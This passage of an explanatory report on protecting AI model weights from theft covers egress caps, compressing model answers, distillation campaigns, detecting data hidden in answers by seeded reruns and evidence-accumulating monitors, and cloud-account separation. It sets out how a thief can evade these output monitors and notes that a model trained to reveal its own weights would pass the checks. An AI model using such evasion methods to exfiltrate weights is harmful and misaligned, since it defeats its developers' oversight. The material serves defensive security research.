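Compression shortens the time a thief needs to transfer the weights, so a developer might try to make them harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a small model, which became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. In the example of sixteenfold compression, that might lengthen the transfer from 12.5 days to just under 14.

Brown and colleagues also tested a moving-target defence, which Greenblatt had suggested. The server rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so pieces copied on different days should no longer fit together. They found that a thief could work out the arrangement and undo it with little effort, at least for the single layer in their main test. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but they didn't find it dependable.

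Brown and colleagues got their best results from forensic watermarks, identifying marks hidden in the weights. Each mark held a 128-bit message recording when and where the copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. They could still read the message without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, a short run by the standards of model training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

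A developer that gives each site's copy of the weights a different watermark could tell from a leaked copy which site to investigate, and would have evidence for a lawsuit. But it would first have to obtain the stolen weights, which might be possible if a criminal posts them online or sells them, but not if an intelligence service keeps them on its own machines. Watermarks also don't slow the theft, so they can't make up for a loose cap on outbound data.

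### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

How useful these delays are depends on what the defender does with the time. A fast theft takes minutes or hours, too little time for people to react. An intruder who controls 10,000 servers could take 100 MB from each and have a terabyte almost at once. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for someone to notice, investigate and cut the connection. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models overtake the stolen one before the thief has all of it.

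An egress cap is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones. Monitoring then has to catch the thief, or force the thief to go so slowly that the theft isn't worth finishing. Catching the thief late still helps, because part of a model is worth much less than all of it.

A cap could make theft slow even without monitoring, but it would be too strict for almost any service. For the theft of 2 TB of weights to take two years, total outbound data could be no more than 2.7 GB a day, or about 170 MB a day if the thief can shrink the weights sixteenfold. OpenAI's APIs probably produce that much text every few seconds. A limit this strict would suit an archive of old checkpoints, because it doesn't serve customers.

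The worst case for a working service is a thief who stops hiding and takes over the entire allowance. At 1 TB a day, a 125 GB copy gets out in three hours and a 20 GB copy in 29 minutes. Customers would stop getting answers and the company would know within minutes that something was wrong, but somebody would still have to decide to cut off a service customers pay for, possibly in the middle of the night. A cap therefore needs an automatic cut-off, or staff on duty with the authority to disconnect the service, because heavily compressed weights could otherwise still be stolen quickly.

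### What gets out under any cap

An intruder who controls the servers but can't remove the weights could run the model there, with the developer's filters and logs switched off, and send out only the answers. At 2 bytes a token, a 10,000-token answer is 20 KB, so 50,000 of them fit in a gigabyte. Greenblatt considered this kind of misuse far less bad than losing the weights, though still capable of causing huge problems. The intruder loses access when the developer regains control of the machines, whereas someone with a stolen copy can keep using it. The developer may also eventually notice the intrusion because it uses processors the developer is paying for.

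Source code and passwords are also small enough to fit under a cap. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) points out that limiting a leak to a few hundredths of a bit per token could make bulk theft of weights very slow but doesn't protect such small secrets.

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, since the distiller only needs the model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

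In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Moonshot allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. China's embassy had called similar accusations in an April White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

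Billions of tokens are very little data. Even 100 billion would come to only 200 GB, which over the period in the advisory is about 0.3 GB a day, or 0.03% of a 1 TB daily cap. The cap is also meant to let this traffic through, since each answer goes to an account that asked for it. Limits on individual accounts aren't enough either. The April memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, and the agencies describe a gray market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where a request comes from.

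The agencies recommend three countermeasures, none of which involves the total volume of data. Developers should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum. They should share what they find with cloud companies and with each other, because the campaigns spread their requests across many providers. And they should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. An ordinary customer with a large workload who was wrongly suspected would then get worse answers too.

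Sources disagree about how much distillers gain. The agencies describe significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that models built on such "fragile foundations" would be unreliable as methods of detecting and disrupting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies and help them develop defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry China's AI labs much.

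## Can a model's answers be compressed so that the limit can be tighter?

Compressing a model's answers can allow a tighter egress cap without delaying customers. If compression shrinks 1 TB of daily answers to 100 GB, the cap can drop from 1 TB to 100 GB a day. A thief who uses the whole allowance then needs ten days to copy a 1 TB model instead of one.

### How arithmetic coding works

Ordinary compression programs such as gzip save space mainly by replacing repeated strings. A language model can save far more, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses those probabilities to encode the text in fewer bits.

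If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.001. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "Paris" gets an interval 0.9 wide and "Lyon" gets one 0.001 wide. If the next token is "Paris", the encoder keeps that interval and divides it again for the token after. At the end it sends a single number from the last interval. The decoder runs the same model, so it can reproduce the divisions and use the number to recover the tokens one by one.

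A number in a wide stretch takes few binary digits to write down, and a number in a narrow one takes many. The cost of each token is:

bits = −log₂(probability of the token)

"Paris" takes 0.15 bits to encode and "Lyon" takes 10. A hundred tokens as predictable as "Paris" take about 15 bits in total, less than the 16 bits (2 bytes) needed for one uncompressed token. The method is lossless, so the decoder recovers the exact text.

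### A weaker model on both sides

The model that wrote an answer would predict it best, but the decoder sits outside the cap, and nobody wants the protected weights there. Greenblatt's proposal therefore uses a weaker model that the company could afford to lose, such as an open one. It works as follows:

1. An outer data centre receives the customer's question, gives it an ID and passes it to the inner data centre, which holds the protected model.
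2. The protected model writes an answer, and the inner data centre compresses it using the weaker model's predictions.
3. The compressed answer and the ID cross the boundary, where the cap applies.
4. The outer data centre, which has the question and its own copy of the weaker model, decodes the answer and sends it to the customer.

The developer would train the weaker model to imitate the stronger one. It could also train the stronger one to use wording that the weaker one can predict, as long as the answers stay nearly as good. Greenblatt's optimistic figure of a tenth of a bit per token assumes this kind of compression. In an early experiment by Fabien Roger, a small model trained to imitate a larger one compressed the larger model's answers more than sixteenfold, to less than 1 bit per token. The larger model always picked its most likely token, which makes text easier to predict than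 the varied answers many services give.

### Results on real chats

Roy Rinberg and four colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, tested the idea in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the shared model. It compressed chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, to 0.18 of their original size, counting each uncompressed token as about 15 bits. On a similar collection of ChatGPT logs, it reached 0.17, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for four ordinary compression programs.

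Rinberg and colleagues then sorted the chats by topic and trained an adapter, a small add-on file that specialises a model, for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the average ratio fell to 0.09. Role-play compressed best, at 0.05, while general chat and creative writing compressed worst, at 0.11. A real service has to choose the adapter automatically. A program that used only the prompt picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the average ratio was still 0.10 because a wrong adapter usually compresses better than no adapter.

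Adapters helped much less on Wikipedia articles, where they reduced the ratio from 0.176 to 0.148. Chatbots probably reuse phrasing that an adapter can learn, in which case the developer would need new adapters whenever it changed its model. The cap also needs some slack for unusual traffic. Chats about code took twice as much space with a wrong adapter as with the right one, so a cap set to the average could delay answers if customers' habits changed.

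### Rewriting the answer

A customer who never sees the original answer may not need its exact words. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, the large model in their tests, solve 90 competition maths problems and 257 short programming tasks. The model then rewrote each solution as briefly as it could, keeping enough information to infer the result. The rewritten solutions had a compression ratio of about 0.03.

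On the maths problems, rewriting cut the text to about a quarter of its original length, but the compressed size fell by only about half because each remaining character took more bits. Stock phrases such as "Therefore" take very few bits to encode, so removing them saves little.

The 0.03 isn't directly comparable with the 0.09 for chats, because the maths solutions already compressed to 0.073 before rewriting. If rewriting also halved the compressed size of the chats, they would reach about 0.045, but nobody has measured this. Rinberg and colleagues also didn't test whether a person would find the short versions as clear or as useful for learning as the originals.

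### Ten yes-or-no answers

A more drastic method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model outside the boundary, tries to solve the customer's problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers them from inside the boundary, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because the inner data centre can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

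Rinberg and colleagues tested this on eight sets of problems. They took the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, and counted how many Haiku could solve using the method. It solved 23 to 72% of them on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. Ten bits is 0.0006 to 0.004 times the size of a full answer.

However, most of the gain came from Haiku answering its own questions, which requires no outbound data. This alone closed 19 to 67% of the gap on the easier tests and 7 to 36% on the harder ones. Opus's ten bits changed the result by −4 to +9 percentage points, depending on the test. The 72% figure is also based on only 12 problems.

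Some exchanges failed because Haiku's questions checked each step of a wrong approach and Opus's answers confirmed each one. On programming tasks, Haiku's questions covered details such as error handling and missed the bug. Using 100 questions instead of ten helped little. Yes-or-no questions are also a poor way to supply a fact that the small model lacks, such as the decimals of √17. On six of the tests, one version of the method produced wrong answers to up to 11% of the problems that Haiku had already solved.

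It is also unclear whether Opus could see the correct answers in these tests. According to the paper's main text it could, but according to an appendix it relied on its own solutions. In a version where Opus definitely used its own solutions and a judge could end the exchange early, Haiku recovered fewer problems on all eight tests. The published range may therefore be too favourable.

In a companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg concludes that the method isn't ready for production because it works only on some answers. Customers wouldn't know which ones, and Rinberg considers silent failures unacceptable in most sensitive settings. Open-ended work such as giving advice is even harder because it has no correct answer to check against.

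If the method became reliable, the most capable model could run under the tightest transfer limit and send out only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model wrote the text. This would achieve little if theft of the weaker model were also too dangerous to risk.

### What the ratios are worth in days

For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily answers, the time to steal the weights in the worst case is one day divided by the compression ratio:

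| Method | Text tested | Ratio | Cap per day | Days to take 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 1 | 1 TB | 1 |
| General model | Chats | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 |
| Adapter chosen from the prompt | Chats | 0.10 | 100 GB | 10 |
| Right adapter | Chats | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 |
| Brief rewrite | Maths and code | 0.03 | 30 GB | 33 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | Maths, science and code | 0.004 to 0.0006 | 4 GB to 600 MB | 250 to 1,667 |

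The companion post gets 20 days for rewriting by doubling a rough figure of ten days for lossless compression. That is probably closer to what ordinary chats would allow.

The question method can't reach 250 days or more while it fails on some answers, because those answers need a fallback, and even a small share of them would account for most of the data sent. If ten bits were enough for 80% of answers and the other 20% were sent at a compression ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.02, which gives 50 days.

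All these times assume that the thief copies the full-size file. A thief who shrinks the weights sixteenfold, as Brown and colleagues found possible, needs about 17 hours to copy them out at a ratio of 0.09. Rinberg and colleagues argue that weights are generally harder to compress than text, which is true of exact copies, but a thief can accept an inexact one. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an intruder could use the same compression methods to get more secret text out under a given cap.

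Compression doesn't delay the theft of small secrets by much. Rinberg's example is a company that runs a public model on its own premises with a private 100 MB adapter. If the model sends out 1 GB a day, a thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. With a compression ratio of 0.09 and a limit tightened to match, the theft would take about 27 hours.

### What compression costs

Both data centres have to run the weaker model on every token of the answers. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model with half a billion parameters, running on one NVIDIA H100 chip, compressed 81 KB of text a second and decompressed 43 KB. At 2 bytes per token, 1 TB of answers is 500 billion tokens, or about 2 TB of ordinary text. At those speeds, it would take roughly 290 chips to compress that much text in a day and 540 to decompress it.

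A company that sells 500 billion tokens a day can probably afford that. A larger shared model costs more but compresses better. Yan and colleagues tested this on only one file of Wikipedia text, where a model 14 times as large made the compressed output about a quarter smaller.

In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) reached speeds of up to 181 KB a second on an older A100 chip. They judged the method impractical where delay matters, but they were comparing it with ordinary compression programs that handle hundreds of megabytes a second. A chat service only has to compress each answer as fast as the model writes it, and the model also produces its tokens in sequence.

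Even so, decompression could be a bottleneck. The H100 in Yan and colleagues' test decoded 256 pieces of text at once, which works out at about 43 tokens a second for each. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 23 seconds. Decoding six tokens per step roughly doubled the speed, but it also doubled the size of compressed prose and tripled the size of compressed code.

If the inner data centre sent the answer in pieces, most of the 23 seconds would overlap with the writing. Greenblatt suggested sending ten tokens at a time. With the right adapter, the chats took 1.4 bits per token, so ten tokens would take 14 bits. A standard internet message starts with at least 320 bits of addresses and other overhead, so overhead would use almost all of the cap. Greenblatt proposed putting pieces of perhaps 128 answers into each message and writing a new network protocol with very short IDs.

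The two data centres must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where (2048 + 1) − 2048 comes to 0 but 2048 + (1 − 2048) comes to 1. The order a chip uses depends partly on how much work it is doing at once. A tiny difference in the probabilities can make the decoder pick a wrong token, which corrupts everything it decodes afterwards.

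Yan and colleagues fixed the order of the sums, which worked as long as both sides used the same type of chip and software. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) introduced a method that adds "helper bits" to keep the two sides aligned. When Rinberg and colleagues tried it on transcripts of the question game, the compressed text took 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. They regard compression between different kinds of machines as an open problem.

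### Images, speech and long agent runs

Better compression would help much less with images than with text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The standard lossless formats reached 58.5% for images (PNG) and 30.3% for speech (FLAC). Switching to the language model would therefore save about a quarter compared with PNG and a little under half compared with FLAC. In the earlier example of a typical user, one image took about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, so a service that sends many images would gain almost nothing from compressing its text.

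Brown and colleagues suggested producing the sound on other machines, which saves far more. Half an hour of speech is about 4,500 words, or 12 KB before compression, and an ordinary speech program can read them aloud.

Agents carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. They take in far more data than they send out, which makes it easier to stay under an egress cap. Rinberg estimated from the usage of about 20 colleagues that a research team's agents and other software receive roughly 20 times as much data from the team as they send back. If an agent's intermediate reasoning stays inside the inner data centre, the data centre has to store and label it so that later steps can refer to it.

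Much of what agents send out is code, which compresses well. Adams and colleagues shrank Python code elevenfold and Wikipedia text nearly eightfold. Rewriting is riskier for agents than for chatbots, because a command with one changed character may fail or do something else, and often nobody reads it before it runs. So agents would mostly need lossless compression. A single decoding error can also ruin more text because agents' outputs are long, unless the encoder restarts at regular intervals, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed.

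## Can a defender tell whether ordinary answers are carrying stolen data?

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so an egress cap can slow a leak through those answers but can't stop it. An intruder who controls the server can choose how it words each answer. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and the choice among them can carry information to an accomplice who knows what to look for. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is an old practice called steganography.

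### Filters that read the text

The simplest filter looks for patterns such as long strings of random characters or encoded files. It catches a thief who pastes raw data into an answer, but not one who makes even a small effort to disguise it.

A perplexity filter is more general. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference model:

perplexity = 2^(average bits per token)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, where the bits are the same as in arithmetic coding. A text that takes 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, which means the reference model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 take at least 16 bits each on average, so their perplexity is at least 65,536.

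*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes running a small model over all outgoing data and blocking or flagging anything that doesn't resemble natural language. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful, because even if the company let 100 MB of flagged text out every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move 2 TB that way.

Stolen data can look ordinary. One commenter on the proposal objected that natural language allows enough variation in wording to carry any data. The commenter added that text predictable enough to pass the filter is also compressible, and that compressing it gives a hard limit on bytes, which is easier to enforce. Karvonen replied that the filter still helps if the intruder controls only some of the machines, and that hiding more data in a text makes it less predictable, but had no numbers for this trade-off.

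A theoretical result supports the commenter. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any efficient filter there is in principle a way to hide data in text so that the filter flags it hardly more often than it flags innocent text. To do better, the defender needs information that isn't in the text.

### Rerunning the answer with the same seed

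That information is the random seed. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and separate code, called the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one. A computer generates those numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, even if thousands of answers were plausible.

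Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, a paper they later retitled with "Detect" in place of "Prevent", built a defence on this. It works as follows:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the internet logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, picks some of the logged answers at random.
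3. It runs the prompt and the answer through the model together, which gives the probabilities at every position in one pass, and uses the seed to find the prescribed token at each position.
4. It compares these with the tokens the customer received, and the security team investigates any large discrepancies.

The verification server checks each token in the answer using the tokens that were sent before it as context. If it wrote its own answer instead, one different token early on would change everything after it.

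### Why honest reruns differ

Reruns aren't exact, because of the same rounding differences that can spoil decompression, so a mismatch doesn't prove that there was a fault or an attack. These differences can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, because a rounding difference can change which parts handle the token.

The differences are rare and tend to cluster. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers to a single prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed, and arranged them as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one next token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%. *DiFR*, a companion paper on checking inference by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two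 or three candidates.

The verification server therefore gives each token a score that estimates how likely ordinary rounding noise is to have produced it. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks "cat" if it falls below 0.60 and "dog" if it falls between 0.60 and 0.90. If the seed gives 0.61, the sampler should pick "dog". But if noise typically shifts the boundary by 0.01, an honest server would pick "cat" about 16% of the time, so the mismatch is only weak evidence of stolen data. If the seed gives 0.75, noise can't plausibly explain "cat".

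A token that scores above a threshold counts as safe. A lower-scoring token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's eight most likely choices, and as dangerous if it isn't.

### How much can still get out

The scores also put a ceiling on what a thief can hide:

most bits a token can carry = log₂(number of tokens the check would accept)

A token carries no information if the check would accept only one token at that position, and at most one bit if it would accept two. Adding up these limits over an answer gives the most data the answer could carry without raising an alarm, whatever method the thief uses.

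This bound favors the thief by assuming that the accomplice knows the seed and has the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues proved tighter bounds for a thief who has less information. The tightest holds only if a trusted system sends the inference server its random numbers one at a time, each only after the server has committed to the previous token.

Tests on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, measured the most stolen data a thief could hide in ordinary answers. The tests used 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information that the tokens could carry. At that rate, a service that sends 1 TB a day would leak at most 5 GB daily, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

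The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can send any tokens at all, at about 16 bits each. That thief's answers would be gibberish, and a perplexity filter would catch them. In the compression tests, real chats compressed to about 1.4 bits per token, which is roughly the most that natural-looking text could hide. A 200-fold reduction from 16 bits leaves 0.08 bits per token, so the slowdown is closer to 17-fold for a thief who already writes natural-looking text. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different models.

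The ceiling also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that an attacker who chooses the prompts can double the leak, which cuts the 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the body puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. There is no results table, but the graphs plot the rate in percent, so the measured rate was almost certainly 0.01%. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token wrongly marked dangerous, compared with over 99% at a rate of 1%. Up to another 0.5% of tokens, or two or three per 500-token answer, were marked suspicious.

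### From odd tokens to an alarm

Even at 0.01%, an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token would go off constantly. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the scores. A follow-up from October 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the first-dangerous-token rule and got a false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest answers, because honest noise occasionally produces unlikely tokens. The same rule missed every run of an attack by someone who didn't know the seed, because it reacted only to unlikely tokens and this attack produced none.

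The follow-up, which shares an author at Anthropic with the original, proposes collecting evidence across whole answers. The seed determines how far the prescribed token was ahead of the runner-up. Honest mismatches are common when that lead is tiny (10 to 40% of tokens) and very rare when it is wide (under 0.1%). The monitor therefore notes whether each answer contains a mismatch despite a lead of at least a certain size, and it repeats this for seven sizes. For each size, it keeps a running total that starts at 1:

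new evidence = old evidence × (1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic, these changes cancel out on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, and the same limit applies to the evidence. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

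In the tests it never raised one. It caught every run of the attack without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked slowly was much harder to catch:

| Model | Tokens that differ in honest reruns | Fastest leak tested with the seed, bits per token | Runs caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
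| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

Detection failed on two of the four models, both of which use a mixture-of-experts design. Their outputs vary more between reruns even when no data is hidden in them. Four models are too few to show that the design caused the failures, but if it did, that would be a problem for developers who use it in their largest models.

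At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends 500 billion tokens a day would leak 1.9 GB a day if the thief controlled every answer. A full 1 TB copy would take about a year and a half to steal, but a copy one-sixteenth the size would take 33 days. The monitor might do better in practice. These tests estimated the honest rate from only 125 answers per model, so they had to leave a wide margin for error, while a company could use millions of answers. The company would have to recalibrate the monitor whenever it changed its software, and perhaps whenever customers started asking different kinds of questions.

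The leak also grows with the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that 0.1 bits per token get past the check and considers a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, 1 TB of stolen data could leave in under three days. That cluster would write about seven times as much text as Google's model APIs probably did in October, but the example shows why a defender who verifies outputs still needs to limit their total volume.

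### Removing the noise

Software that fixes the order in which numbers are added, like the software Yan and colleagues used for compression, can make reruns on matching chips produce identical results. A thief could then no longer disguise stolen data as ordinary numerical variation between runs, and a single mismatch would be enough to justify an investigation. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, DeepSeek published such software in 2026 for a large mixture-of-experts model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

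This conflicts with another goal, which is to keep whoever broke into the inference server from breaking into the verification server the same way. Using different chips and software for the two servers would help, but it adds noise. Karvonen and colleagues' basic test could detect a small change in the sampler's settings on Qwen3-30B-A3B when both sides used the same chips and software, but not when the test had to accept honest results from two types of NVIDIA chip.

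### Costs and trust

Checking answers for hidden data takes little computing, because reading an answer in one pass is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, and a company only has to check a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which reaches 99% at 460 answers. A 99% chance of including at least 100 of them requires a sample of 12,460, however many answers the company sends in total. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking that many 500-token answers would cost about $20. The sample has to be larger if the thief alters fewer answers or hides so little data in each that the monitor needs many of them to detect the leak.

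Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would remove the need to trust a second server, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

The harder part is building systems that an intruder on the inference server can't tamper with. The verification server has to run the intended code, and because it holds a copy of the weights, it is a new target. It only needs to send out verdicts, so the developer can give it a very low egress cap or disconnect it most of the time. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest running it in an enclave, or having independent teams run several verification servers.

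The logs must match what was actually sent out, and it must be impossible to alter them afterwards. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The seeds must come from a trusted source, because an intruder who can influence them may be able to send data in answers that pass every check.

### What the check doesn't cover

Verification covers only the words of the answers, so a thief can still steal the weights through the timing of messages, a backup or a developer's account. It also misses distillation, because the answers used are genuine, and leaks by a model trained to reveal its own weights, because a rerun would produce the same output.

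The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique where a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. It can make a service 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Rinberg and colleagues describe how to extend the check to cover it, but some versions accept more than one possible token, which would let a thief hide more data in the answers.

Checking a sample of answers reveals a leak only after some of the data has left. The developer can then isolate the server or slow down the accounts that received the answers. Holding every answer until it passes the check would stop more data from leaving, but the developer would have to check all the traffic and customers would wait longer.

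Developers have a reason to build this check even if they aren't worried about theft, because it also finds bugs. In 2025, Anthropic's models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the fault went unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues needed only 300 tokens to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly swapped in a model cut down to 4 bits per parameter. They released their code for vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. Rinberg and colleagues thank one engineer for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't name a company.

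## What does dividing compute among separate cloud accounts prevent?

A thief who signs in with a stolen password can copy the weights file straight from storage, and checking the model's answers won't prevent that. To limit what a thief can reach with one password, a developer can divide its storage and computing among several cloud accounts. Hundreds of people and programs may work inside one cloud account, so it is different from a person's login. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) calls accounts the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. The nearest equivalent is a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Microsoft Azure.

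### Permission from both sides

According to AWS's *SRA building blocks*, users and programs start with no permissions, so an administrator has to grant each permission. The administrator can attach it to the requester, usually a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily), or to the resource requested, such as a storage bucket.

Within one account, permission from either the requester's policy or the resource's policy is enough, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. Between two accounts, AWS allows a request only if both accounts allow it. An explicit denial in either account overrides any grant.

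AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of a developer, Carlos, who tries to save a file to a log bucket in another account. The request fails because his role forbids access to log buckets, and the other account hasn't given him access to it either. He then saves the file to the production bucket, which both accounts allow. His role would also let him delete files there, but he can't because the other account lets him only read and write.

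The difference between needing one grant and needing two matters most when people make mistakes. Suppose a company has 200 roles that should never read the weights, and each side's rules have a 2% chance of letting a given role in by accident. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a role can read the weights is:

one account: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

separate accounts: 0.02² = 0.04%

In one account, about eight of the 200 roles could read the weights. With separate accounts, there is only about an 8% chance that even one role could. The 8% figure assumes that mistakes in the two sets of rules are independent, but real mistakes are less so because the same engineer often writes both sets from the same template.

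### What it takes to share a model

Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* lists the steps for loading a model into Bedrock from a bucket in another account. If the company has encrypted the bucket with its own key, it needs four grants:

| Account | Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the weights | Storage | A named role in the other account can list and read the files |
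| Owner of the weights | Encryption key | The same role can use the key to decrypt them |
| Recipient | Role, for storage | The role can read that bucket |
| Recipient | Role, for the key | The role can use that key |

The import fails if any of the four is missing. A company can put different people in charge of the bucket and the key, so that no single employee can give another account access to the weights. The account numbers in AWS's sample rules don't match the explanation next to them, so these rules are probably easy to get wrong.

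Some defaults are safe even if a developer forgets to change them. When a developer trains a model with SageMaker, another AWS service, and doesn't choose a key, SageMaker uses a default storage key that AWS doesn't let accounts share, so the transfer fails.

A company can also share a custom model that is already in Bedrock. By default, the model is available only in the account and Region (one of AWS's geographic areas) where it was created, according to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* states that both accounts must belong to the same organisation. The role that shares the model needs permissions for Bedrock and for AWS's resource-sharing service, and the recipient needs permission to decrypt the model if the company encrypted it with its own key. The recipient then makes a copy, so every share adds another copy to guard, and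 withdrawing the permission later presumably doesn't erase it.

### Rules that bind administrators

An account's administrator can normally grant any permission in it, and so can a thief with the administrator's password. AWS therefore lets a company group its accounts into an organisation and set permission limits at the organisation level.

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes one kind of limit, which applies to the users and roles in an account, including the root user, its most powerful login. These policies grant no permissions, and any action they forbid fails even if the account's administrator has given someone every permission available. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes a second kind, which limits what anyone, including people outside the organisation, can do to its files and keys.

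A company can combine these limits into a data perimeter, which AWS defines as a set of rules that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* lists six objectives. The attempts in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Objective | Where the rule applies | An attempt it should block |
|---|---|---|
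| Only trusted identities can reach the company's resources | Files and keys | A stranger reads a bucket that someone left open |
| Only trusted identities can work from the company's network | Network | An employee uses a personal cloud login on a company server |
| The company's identities can reach only trusted resources | Users and roles | An employee copies weights to a bucket in a personal account |
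| Only trusted resources are reachable from the company's network | Network | Malicious code on a server writes to the thief's bucket |
| The company's identities can work only from expected networks | Users and roles | A thief uses a stolen access key from home |
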